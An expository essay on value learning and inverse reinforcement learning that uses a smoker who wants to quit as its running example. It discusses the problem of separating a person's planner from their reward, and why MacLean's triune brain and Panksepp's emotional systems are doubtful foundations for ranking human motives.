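# Layered models of human motivation as a foundation for value learning

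## Value learning and three meanings of a layer

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings and statements, instead of having its designers write everything out in advance. This is useful because nobody knows how to define success at cleaning a table or scrambling an egg in one line, as a programmer can for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw). These examples come from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that both try to recover preferences from behaviour.

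Chatbots are commonly trained with a form of value learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to give the preferred kind. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that this procedure rests on revealed preference theory, the economic doctrine that a person's choices show what she prefers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that the procedure treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

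A layered model of human motivation might address that complaint. Human motivation may have layers, with innate drives such as hunger and pain at the bottom and considered values at the top. If so, an AI system that knew about the layers might be able to tell which layer a piece of evidence is about. Versions of this idea exist in neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and AI safety, but the definition of a layer differs among them. Whether any of them helps depends on what exactly goes wrong without a layered model.

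Suppose a woman buys a packet of cigarettes most days but says she wants to quit. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimated that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit; 53.3% tried and 8.8% succeeded. If an AI assistant does this woman's shopping, should it put cigarettes in the weekly order?

### From behaviour back to reward

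The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions a person can take, and the probability of each next state given the current state and her action. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each combination of state and action. A *policy* π specifies what she does in each state. For the smoker, one state might be "outside the shop, no cigarettes left" and another "in the doctor's surgery, facing a question about smoking". Her actions include buying, walking past, and saying a sentence.

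A fully rational agent picks the policy with the highest expected total reward, discounting later rewards by a factor β between 0 and 1:

V(s) = max over π of E[ R(s₀, a₀) + β R(s₁, a₁) + β² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward function from its behavior, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy. Because people are inconsistent, most versions assume that they are rational with some noise. The person takes an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's long-run value and σ sets the amount of noise. Under this assumption, people choose better actions more often, and their errors are random.

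The method works well where that assumption roughly holds, as it does for drivers, who mostly want to get where they are going. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, a team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The smoker is a harder case because her errors, if they are errors, are in the same direction every evening. A model that allows only for random noise will infer that she prefers to smoke, with more certainty after each packet. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine learning researchers, simulated this kind of mistake with a woman who puts off writing a paper until the last of nine days. After six days, the noisy-rational model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A model that allowed for people overweighting the near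 future never reached that conclusion.

Her statements are often better evidence of what she wants than her other behavior. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that it is much easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to demonstrate the wish by making it oneself several days running. But people say they want to quit for various reasons, including that their doctor is watching, so the assistant needs a model of how wants lead to statements, just as it needs one of how they lead to purchases. Ratings of a chatbot's answers require such a model too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) points out that any algorithm that learns from such feedback assumes some model of how people form the preferences they express, whether or not its designers spell the model out.

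### One equation with two unknowns

Some ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning has been familiar from the start and is fairly benign. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good. For any function h of the state, adding β·E[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward, where s′ is the next state, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Observing a rational agent in new circumstances reduces this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments whose dynamics differ enough can determine the reward up to a constant. For example, if the price of cigarettes rises or the shop moves a mile away, a rational smoker's response shows how much she would give up for them.

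*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a worse ambiguity, which arises when the agent may be irrational. In the paper's terms, a person's *planner* p is whatever turns her reward function R into her behaviour π, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all her rationality, biases and lapses. The learner can observe π, but must infer R without knowing p.

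They assume that the learner already knows her complete policy, π, and so can predict what she would do in any situation. Even then, every reward function has some planner that turns it into her actual behaviour. To prove this, it is enough to choose the planner that returns π whatever the reward. Three pairs of planner and reward are especially easy to construct.

| Planner | Reward function | The smoker on this reading |
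|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants the cigarettes, and she wants to utter the words "I want to quit" |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She hates smoking and hates saying that she wants to quit, and she does both because she always picks the worst option |
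| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing, and her behaviour merely happens |

Her friends would say that she values her health and is weak in the evenings, which is a fourth pair, with a complicated planner. All four pairs predict the same purchases and the same sentences. Flipping the signs in the friends' version gives another pair that fits, because if (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Under this pair, she values illness and pursues it incompetently.

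Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, however the assistant acts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Without an assumption about the planner, that reward function cannot be ruled out as hers.

Better-designed experiments help only when the experimenter already knows a lot about the planner. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. A user with a fixed perceptual bias registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds at rate μ therefore seems to the user to succeed at rate uμ + v(1 − μ). Suppose the smoker enjoys 40% of her cigarettes and remembers half of the others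 as enjoyable. Her perceived rate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased smoker who enjoys 70%. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method using actions alone can tell such a pair apart better than chance.

They also found a way to detect one kind of bias, in which the user discounts bad news in proportion to her confidence, as in confirmation bias. An observer can make one option fail repeatedly and see whether she abandons it, as an unbiased user would, or keeps choosing it. But the test works because they built into the proof the assumption that both kinds of user are otherwise orderly learners who pursue what they experience as success.

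### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists routinely face underdetermination and mostly deal with it by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor doesn't rule out the anti-rational smoker, even though that explanation looks contrived.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Running any planner and reward that fit the smoker yields her policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with a few extra lines. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But each of the three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra lines, such as "return π" or "score 1 for agreeing with π and take the maximum", so their complexity is within a small constant of the minimum. Flipping both signs adds only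 a few characters, so the friends' version has almost the same length as the version with both signs flipped.

The friends' version is probably long, because it has to specify how far she falls short of her values and in which circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to shift people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to contain thousands of facts like that. Writing it would also require choosing between people's conflicting judgements about what counts as irrational, which vary with culture and even with the order of the questions.

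This last step is an argument, presented as a conjecture. A critic might object that a compact program for human behaviour might naturally contain a part that holds goals, because goals help predict how people change their plans when they learn something new. Even then, simplicity could not single out the sensible pair, because the degenerate pairs are already about as short as a pair can be, and the sensible one could at best tie with them. The argument's other weak point is that program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol, but the designer would need to know the right answer already.

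Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached much the same conclusion informally. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of everything she would do after any sequence of observations. He thought even this problem was wide open. He argued that a perfect predictive model yields a perfect mimic, which will buy the cigarettes whenever she would. To do better than mimicry, a system needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it cannot get that model by predicting her more accurately.

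People nonetheless judge one another's wants and weaknesses daily, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, and compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A value learner also needs such assumptions. It could assume, for instance, that what people say when calm is better evidence of what they want than what they do late at night.

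Facts about what happens inside a person's head can make such assumptions easier to state. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confident manner that he holds a better hand. The two readings assign opposite rewards to the same action. If we could read her algorithm and saw that it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that exceeded one half, we could tell that she wanted the money. But variables in the brain are not labelled, so this works only if the one that looks like "chance of winning" really is that.

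Psychology and neuroscience are the obvious places to look for the labels. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) proposed that value learners start from the neuropsychology of human values. They added that much of that science is in dispute and that its key findings should be replicated first. Getting the psychology roughly right seems to matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors were smaller in experiments where the models were less wrong.

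### Three things a layer can be

A layered model is one candidate for the psychology. The trouble is that the word "layer" covers three different ideas.

Some writers distinguish layers by the evolutionary age of brain parts. In their view, the subcortical structures, which lie beneath the cerebral cortex and include the hypothalamus and brainstem, hold ancient drives, and the newer cortex holds reason and foresight. Comparing the brains of different animals can support or refute this claim about anatomy and evolutionary history.

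A second group of theories divides motivation by mechanism. One process might store how much reward each action has brought in the past and repeat the most rewarding one, while another works out the consequences of each option each time. This difference in computation does not imply that either process evolved first, and a programmer can build both into the same machine.

Philosophers tend to mean a different division, between the desires a person endorses and those she disowns, as in Harry Frankfurt's account of desires about one's own desires. The evidence for this division is what the smoker thinks of her craving when she considers it.

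These three distinctions don't always coincide. The craving may sometimes be old, automatic and disowned, and the wish to quit new, deliberate and endorsed, but other combinations are possible. Suppose she runs out one night, remembers that the corner shop closes at nine, looks up the buses and goes to the petrol station instead. She is using planning, which people credit to the cortex, to satisfy a desire she disowns. A month later she wakes up coughing and throws the packet away in a fright. Fear of suffocating is a very old motive, and here it leads her to do what she endorses. Eventually, after much practice, she refuses a friend's cigarette before she has thought about it, so a response she fully endorses has become automatic.

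Her brother smokes as much as she does. He has read about the risks, thought them over, and would rather keep smoking. The craving may arise in the same part of the brain and work the same way in both of them, but they differ in their attitude towards it. A theory of brain parts or of mechanisms could fully explain craving without capturing that difference.

Steinhardt and Evans raise a similar puzzle about whether an observer can learn anything about a pilot's values from seeing him hit back by reflex when someone attacks him. Someone who sorts by mechanism might discount the blow because the pilot didn't deliberate first, while someone who sorts by endorsement would have to ask the pilot, who may be very glad he did it. Steinhardt and Evans worry that an AI system with an off-the-shelf method for recognising actions in video would settle this question without anyone noticing it.

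So evidence for a layer in one sense is not evidence for a layer in the others. For example, the argument "The craving comes from an old part of the brain, so it is not what she really wants" has a premise about anatomy and a conclusion about authority, with no step connecting them.

### Four questions for any layered theory

A value learner's designer could reasonably put the following to each theory that divides motivation into parts.

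1. How does the theory draw the line: by the age of brain parts, by mechanism, by endorsement, or by some mixture?
2. Can an experiment move one part while the other stays fixed? Psychologists call such a result a dissociation. A drug that dulled the smoker's craving and left her wish to quit as strong as before would be an example. It is better still to have a second treatment that does the reverse, because a single system may simply have one output that is easier to disturb.
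3. Does the division improve prediction? A model with more parts will nearly always fit old data more closely, so the test has to be on new situations, against a rival that has no layers.
4. Does anything in the division settle which part should count when the parts conflict?

Even with good answers to the questions about the line, the experiments and the predictions, the question of what should count would remain open. Suppose the science of smoking has gone as well as it could. Researchers have isolated a smoker's craving, of strength C, and her concern for health, of strength H. The probability that she buys a packet is 1/(1 + exp(H − C)), so she buys more often than not when the craving is stronger. The drug lowers only C, and a frightening X-ray raises only H. The formula predicts her purchases in both cases, and in cases nobody has tried before.

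That formula has at least three readings. Her reward might be her health, with the craving as interference. It might be the pleasure of smoking, with the worry about health as an anxious bias that she would be better off without. Or it might be the whole of C − H, with no bias anywhere, in which case she is making a trade-off. The planner problem therefore remains, even though the parts are better labelled. All three readings give the same probabilities in every experiment, including the ones with the drug and the X-ray, but they call for different actions from the assistant. On the first reading, it should drop the cigarettes from the order. On the second, it should buy them and hide the leaflets. On the third, it should buy them whenever C is larger than H.

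The measured strengths, C and H, don't decide it either, because they reflect how hard each motive pushes her, not how much weight it deserves. Her complaint is that the craving pushes too hard. Appealing to what the brain is for also doesn't help. Christiano remarks that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone was looking for.

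A sound division can make the missing assumption short enough to write down. "Count H and treat C as interference" is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The smoker might accept it, but her brother would not. Somebody had to show that C and H exist and can be told apart before either of them could be asked about the assumption or a designer could build it in.

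## The triune brain and why biologists rejected it

The best-known attempt to sort human motives by evolutionary age is the triune brain, a theory that the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s and still defended in a 1990 book. Biologists who study the evolution of nervous systems gave the theory up decades ago, but it is still popular elsewhere, and some of MacLean's laboratory findings hold up. The theory says that people have three brains, which evolution added one after another. On this view, the smoker's craving could come from an old brain and her wish to quit from a new one, and a value learner's designer would know where to look for each.

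### Three brains in one

MacLean's *The Brain's Generation Gap*, based on lectures from 1971 and 1972, describes "a hierarchy of three-brains-in-one". He compared the three brains to linked computers, each with its own kind of intelligence, memory and sense of time.

| Formation | Main tissue | Origin, according to MacLean | Functions, according to MacLean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptilian | The basal ganglia, clumps of neurons deep in the forebrain | Reptiles | Choosing a home, defending territory, hunting, mating and forming hierarchies; routine, ritual and imitation |
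| Paleomammalian | The limbic system, a ring of cortex around the brainstem plus the structures it connects to | Early mammals | Emotion; feeding, fighting and sex; parental care and play |
| Neomammalian | The neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain | Later mammals, with the greatest growth in humans | Language, arithmetic and abstract thought; foresight |

MacLean's evidence for the reptilian brain came mostly from damaging it. Some squirrel monkeys greet their own reflection with a genital display, which they also use in courtship and threats. *Evolution of the Psychencephalon* (1982) reviews his work on more than 120 of these monkeys. Destroying one part of the basal ganglia, or the fibres leading out of it, could abolish the display or break it into fragments. Yet the monkeys could still defend themselves, and even overpower the dominant animal in a colony. In many other monkeys,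 he removed large parts of the limbic system and neocortex without any visible effect on the display.

He and his colleagues got a similar result with green anole lizards. In this species, each eye sends nearly all its fibres to the opposite side of the brain, so the experimenters could damage the basal ganglia on one side and then cover either eye. A lizard using the eye connected to the damaged side took no interest in a rival, although it could still climb, jump and catch crickets. When it used the other eye, it gave its full challenge display.

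MacLean relied heavily on evidence from epilepsy for his account of the limbic system. Seizures in or near it can begin with strong feelings, from intense fear to ecstasy, and sometimes with a conviction, not tied to any particular idea, of having found the absolute truth. He also described experiments on newborn hamsters that prevented the neocortex from developing. These hamsters played, mated and reared their young much as their littermates did. Hamsters that also lacked a neighbouring part of the limbic cortex did not play, and the females were worse mothers. He wrote that it was as though they had slipped back towards being reptiles.

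MacLean was more careful than many of his followers. He insisted that the three brains have extensive connections and are not autonomous, and noted that no living reptile is an ancestor of the mammals. But he also made the sweeping claims that the two older brains lack the machinery to put anything into words and that the reptilian one is to blame for human intolerance and the struggle for territory. If he was right, the smoker's statement that she wants to quit comes only from her newest brain, and a value learner has to infer the other two brains' motivations from her behaviour.

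### From the laboratory to the textbooks

The astronomer Carl Sagan brought the theory to a wide audience in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which won a Pulitzer Prize. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* partly blames him for the popular version, in which a primitive crocodile, a panicky mouse and a pragmatic human fight for control of the body.

Psychologists adopted it too. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) examined 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Fourteen mentioned brain evolution, and twelve of those contained at least one error of the kind MacLean's theory encourages. One of the twelve was the most widely used textbook in the field, which described brains as growing more complex from sharks to rodents to humans as new systems form on top of old ones,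 much as new landscape covers old. Twenty books is a small sample, though, and a textbook's summary may not match what working psychologists believe.

Some psychologists built the sequence into their own theories. Cesario and colleagues cite a well-known 2001 paper on automatic behaviour, in which Ap Dijksterhuis and John Bargh describe humans as still having the systems found in fish and frogs, along with newer systems that restrain the older ones. Cesario and colleagues see the same idea behind research on willpower, including the marshmallow experiments with children.

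By the time MacLean's 1990 book came out, specialists already understood that its evolutionary account was wrong, and the neurobiologist Anton Reiner criticised it in print the same year. Cesario and colleagues found that neuroscientists cite MacLean's experiments, while psychologists outside neuroscience cite his papers on the triune brain.

### What is wrong with the theory

The textbook sequence of shark, rodent and human wrongly presents living animals as successive stages of evolution. Humans did not descend from rodents, or from any reptile alive today. Mammals and living reptiles share an ancestor from about 320 million years ago, and a lizard's brain has had as long to change since then as a human's. MacLean knew that mammals did not descend from living reptiles, but he still used modern lizards as stand-ins for the extinct reptiles that gave rise to mammals. Brain complexity also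 arose separately in octopuses and their relatives, in some insects, and several times among sharks, bony fish and birds, rather than building up along a single line towards humans.

The idea that evolution laid new brain parts over old ones is wrong about both the bottom layer and the top one. *Scientific American*'s *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, so the "reptilian" brain is much older than reptiles. The top layer isn't new either, since every vertebrate has structures related to the cortex. Cesario and colleagues compare the cortex to a bat's wing, which is a modified forelimb and not an extra limb. MacLean himself came close to conceding that the cortex is an old part that grew. He allowed that reptiles have a rudimentary cortex and supposed that it expanded and became more differentiated in the ancestors of mammals.

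The neocortex expanded enormously in humans, but a part can grow without being new, as the elephant's nose did in becoming a trunk. The expansion therefore doesn't justify calling the neocortex a new layer, even loosely.

The theory also ties more complex abilities to supposedly newer structures, so that reptiles react, early mammals feel, and humans think ahead. But all mammals have a prefrontal cortex, the region psychologists associate with reasoning and planning, and researchers still argue about whether the human one is unusually large for the size of the brain. Below the cortex, the division between feeling and thinking is hard to find. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) note in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* that the hippocampus belongs to MacLean's emotional brain but is mainly involved in memory, and that emotional responses involve activity in the cortex and brainstem as well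 as the limbic system.

Birds are a harder case for the theory because many are clever but none has a neocortex, the third of MacLean's brains. *Quanta Magazine*'s *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* reports that ravens plan for the future, crows count and use tools, and chickadees remember where they have hidden tens of thousands of seeds. If foresight needs a neocortex, ravens should not be able to plan.

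### The evidence from cells

Until recently, most of the argument was about the shapes and connections of large brain regions. Single-cell RNA sequencing now lets biologists match cell types across species by recording which genes each cell is using. If mammals had simply added new brains to a reptile's, the old regions should contain cell types that lizards share, and the types that lizards lack should be concentrated in the new regions.

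David Hain, Gilles Laurent and colleagues tested this on a lizard, the Australian bearded dragon, in *Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022). According to the Max Planck Society's *Dragons and brain evolution*, they profiled over 280,000 cells, identified 233 types of neuron and compared them with existing data from mice. Lizard and mouse neurons fell into common families, which probably date back to the two animals' shared ancestor. Within these families, some types matched closely and others had diverged, and most brain areas contained both. Hain and colleagues concluded that this rules out "a simple categorization of the brain into ancestral and novel areas".

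The thalamus, which lies beneath the cortex and passes it information from the senses, is a particular problem for MacLean's model. One group of thalamic neurons has changed a great deal since the lizard and mammal lineages split, as have the regions it connects to, so the parts beneath the cortex did not stay the same while the cortex grew.

Matching cells by gene use can mislead, because similar cells may do different jobs and different cells may do the same job. Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 found a case of different cells doing the same job in birds. They bear on a dispute about the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals. In birds it consists mainly of clumps of neurons instead of layers. In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that these clumps contain circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex, and he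 inferred that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later, Luis Puelles found that the neocortex and its apparent counterpart in birds grow from different regions of the embryo, and he inferred that they had evolved separately.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, traced how these circuits form in embryos. In mammals, birds and reptiles, one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. The team injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which shows when each neuron formed.

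In mice, the output neurons form before the receivers, and the combining neurons form last. In the chick's main visual circuit, the receivers form first. In a second chick circuit, higher in the brain, neurons born at the same stage end up in all three roles. Geckos seem to have one circuit that develops in the mammalian order and one that develops in the chick order. However, the team had only two or three gecko embryos per stage, so it ran no statistical tests on them.

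In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues sequenced 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens and compared them with cells from lizards and mice. Nearly all of the chicken's inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, had clear counterparts in mice, as did excitatory neurons in parts of the hippocampus. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had mostly diverged, with a few exceptions such as a group that resembles neurons in the deep layers of mammalian cortex. They also found that two parts of the chicken pallium begin in different regions of the embryo and become more similar in their gene use late in development.

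Researchers still disagree about what this means for the old dispute. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told *Quanta* that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the results fit Karten's ideas better. Neither view gives MacLean's model much support. If birds and mammals inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, it is at least 320 million years old and did not originate in mammals. If they evolved it separately, an animal can have the abilities MacLean attributed to the third brain without having that brain.

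If the second possibility is correct, MacLean was partly right, because many of the neocortex's excitatory neurons would be new in mammals. Zaremba and colleagues think that innovations in the pallium probably helped birds become intelligent. So new kinds of neuron may well have contributed to new abilities, but they arose within a region that all vertebrates have, and they work alongside inhibitory neurons of very old types.

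The list of new types may also shrink as biologists search more widely. In June 2026, Eli Gumnit, a doctoral student in Tosches's laboratory, and his collaborators reported cells in species ranging from chickens to salamanders to fish that have the same core genetic regulators as Cajal-Retzius cells, which help to organise the layers of the developing cortex. Biologists had thought for over a century that only mammals had Cajal-Retzius cells, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had found none in the chick pallium. Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026) describes the mammalian cortex as an elaborate renovation. The fish cells support that description, since they made little of a protein that is central to the layering of the cortex.

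### Old circuits and a different kind of hierarchy

This doesn't mean that every part of the brain is equally changeable. Many circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus are ancient, and mammals still depend on them. MacLean's hamster experiments remain good evidence that a mammal can mate, play and raise its young without a neocortex, but they give little support to the idea that the rest is an earlier animal's brain, because the remaining parts had also kept evolving in the hamster's lineage.

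Hierarchy also has serious defenders. Sherman and Usrey (2026), in *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution*, argue that evolution elaborated existing circuits and added new ones without replacing the old ones. As a result, the cortex controls behaviour indirectly, through signals that neurons in the fifth of its six layers send down to older motor centres. Sherman and Usrey suggest that attention may come from competition among these signals at bottlenecks below the cortex. They also think that the copies of motor commands a brain uses to keep track of its own movements come from branches of the same pathways. They object that most computational models of the brain leave out the subcortical parts and treat movement as the last step of processing.

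Experiments on the descending fibres fit this account. *A direction-selective cortico-brainstem pathway adaptively modulates innate behaviors* describes earlier work in which researchers disrupted specific pathways from the cortex to the brainstem. They found that these pathways change how brainstem centres respond to sights and sounds, and help innate behaviours adapt to new conditions.

Sherman and Usrey's hierarchy describes which circuits act through which others. Although it includes newer circuits added to older ones, it does not have MacLean's separate brain for each stage of evolution, with its own intelligence and goals. The smoker's cortex acts through older motor centres both when she reaches for a packet and when she pushes it away. She also depends on the brainstem to move her lips and tongue when she says that she wants to quit. A value learner therefore cannot treat her purchases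 as the output of an old brain and her statements as the output of a new one. A higher place in this hierarchy means only that a circuit is further from the muscles, which is no evidence that its goals are closer to what she really wants.

One can defend a division between the limbic system and the neocortex without the evolutionary story. In *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) call the lizard brain story "utterly false" and note that all vertebrates have essentially the same segments from forebrain to spinal cord. But they also found that the sizes of the two systems vary across 182 mammal species in a way that suggests a trade-off between them.

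They first estimated how large each part of the brain should be from the size of a core that includes the brainstem. When the core doubles in volume, the neocortex grows by a factor of about 2^1.40, or 2.6, and the smell regions by about 2^0.66, or 1.6. Species with a larger neocortex than this rule predicts tend to have smaller smell regions than predicted (correlation −0.63), while the parts of the limbic system tend to be large or small together. The armadillo, for example, has a hippocampus twice the expected size and a neocortex 2.8 times smaller than expected.

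To explain the pattern, Imam and colleagues mapped what artificial neural networks had learned from different kinds of data onto a flat sheet, like a piece of cortex. Networks trained on images, sounds and touch produced orderly maps, in which neighbouring points stand for neighbouring parts of the input, while those trained on smells and on memory for relations produced broken-up maps. The two brain systems may therefore each suit a different kind of information. The simulation shows that this explanation could work, but not that the brain evolved this way. Nor does the division between the two systems separate drives from values, since Imam and colleagues note that the hippocampus and the neocortex both deal with emotion, events and models of the world.

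### Age is no guide to which motives count

A designer who wanted to rank motives by the age of their brain tissue would need to know how old each piece of tissue is and which piece each motive belongs to. Hain and colleagues found that most brain areas contain both old and new neuron types, so an area may not have a single age. Matching each motive to one piece is also doubtful if, as Steffen and colleagues argue, emotion and thought depend on networks that cross MacLean's boundaries. So it is doubtful that the smoker's craving comes from an old part of the brain, and even if it did, that alone would not show that the craving isn't what she really wants.

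Whether a drive is innate is a separate question from how long ago it evolved. By MacLean's own account, nursing and parental care developed in the transition from reptiles to mammals, so the tendency to look after one's young is innate but much more recent than the basal ganglia. He also suggested that the basal ganglia, which are some of the oldest tissue in the forebrain, store learned skills, such as playing a piece of music by heart. A theory can therefore separate innate drives from learned goals without saying when any part of the brain evolved, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes does in a model that he distinguishes from the triune brain.

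MacLean's scheme gives odd results even when it is right about where a motive comes from. He traced a mother's care for her children largely to the limbic system, but few mothers would want an AI system to discount that care because of its origin. The smoker's brother, who has thought it over and prefers to keep smoking, would have the same right to object if the system discounted his preference. A designer can still justify discounting the smoker's craving by how it arises or by what she thinks of it, but not by its evolutionary age.

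## Panksepp's seven emotional systems and the case against them

Affective neuroscience is the study of how brains produce feelings. Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017), who named the field, worked mostly on rats, guinea pigs and other animals because he thought human feelings begin in circuits that all mammals inherit. He described seven such circuits and called them primary emotional systems. They would be more useful than MacLean's three brains to someone designing a value learner, because they are a short list of innate drives, each with a circuit that an experimenter can switch on.

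Many researchers still use the list. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, a 2025 review, describes Panksepp's theory as the most prominent of its kind in research on animals, and *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) applies it to psychiatry. Others think the list is a mistake. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has argued since 2006 that the evidence for separate, built-in emotions is weak. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepts that mammals share circuits for survival but denies that activity in those circuits amounts to an emotion.

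### Seven systems and three levels

Panksepp wrote each system's name in capitals to show that he meant a brain system and not the everyday emotion. On his account, RAGE may be necessary for human anger, but it doesn't explain everything that people call anger. The sites in the table come mainly from Panksepp's *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (2007) and from a sympathetic review, Davis and Montag's *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (2019). The periaqueductal gray (PAG), a region of the midbrain, is part of several systems.

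| System | Typical behaviour | Some proposed sites and chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring, foraging, hunting, looking for a mate | Dopamine pathway from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, in the forebrain |
| RAGE | Growling, hissing, attacking | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, PAG |
| FEAR | Freezing, fleeing | Central and lateral amygdala, medial and anterior hypothalamus, upper PAG |
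| LUST | Courtship and mating | Corticomedial amygdala, hypothalamus |
| CARE | Feeding, cleaning and protecting young | Hypothalamus and connected regions; oxytocin promotes it |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Crying out when separated from a parent or companion | Medial thalamus, septal region, upper PAG; opioids and oxytocin calm it |
| PLAY | Wrestling and chasing, mostly among the young | Parafascicular region of the thalamus |

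Panksepp listed four systems in 1982 and had seven by 1998. He considered adding social dominance but decided that animals learn it. He also left out hunger, thirst, and the pleasures and pains of the senses, which he regarded as other kinds of feelings. So even in his view, the seven are only some of a mammal's innate drives.

*Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) distinguishes three levels of emotion. The primary level consists of raw feelings and instinctive actions, which Panksepp thought arise together from the same subcortical circuits. The secondary level is learning, which attaches those feelings to particular things and places. The tertiary level consists of thoughts about feelings. It depends on the neocortex and includes most of what people mean by shame, jealousy or hope. A young rat, for example, fears pain,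 sudden noises and the smell of a cat without learning to, but it has to learn to fear the sight of one. Worrying about cats when none are near would require the tertiary level.

In this scheme, the smoker's craving might be SEEKING that has become attached to cigarettes through learning, while her wish to quit belongs to the tertiary level. But Panksepp held that the lower levels shape the higher ones as a child grows up, and that the higher ones come to regulate the lower ones, so he didn't think of the levels as separate brains with their own goals.

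Panksepp kept some of MacLean's picture of the brain. *Cross-Cultural Affective Neuroscience* describes his theory as largely in line with the triune brain, and he wrote of evolution adding newer parts in front of and beside older ones. The evidence that most brain areas mix old and new types of neuron counts against that. He also believed that the neocortex is essentially a blank slate at birth. Davis and Montag support this with studies of people blind from an early age, whose visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and of ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process vision after surgeons rerouted the input. These cases show that cortex can take on a new function, but not that it starts out blank. The seven systems don't depend on either idea, because if a current at some site makes a cat hiss, it does so however old the site is.

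### Switching a circuit on

In his doctoral research, Panksepp stimulated rats' brains through electrodes and produced two kinds of attack: an apparently enraged attack on another rat and a quiet bite directed at a mouse. The rats would work to turn off the current that caused the first and to get more of the current that caused the second. According to Davis and Montag, researchers later showed that the quiet bite involved the SEEKING system, which makes sense if the rat was hunting.

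Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that we need this kind of evidence. Someone who saw only the two attacks might infer that the rat liked both or hated both. Letting the rat control the current gives separate evidence about the state behind each attack, although we still have to assume that rats work for what they like.

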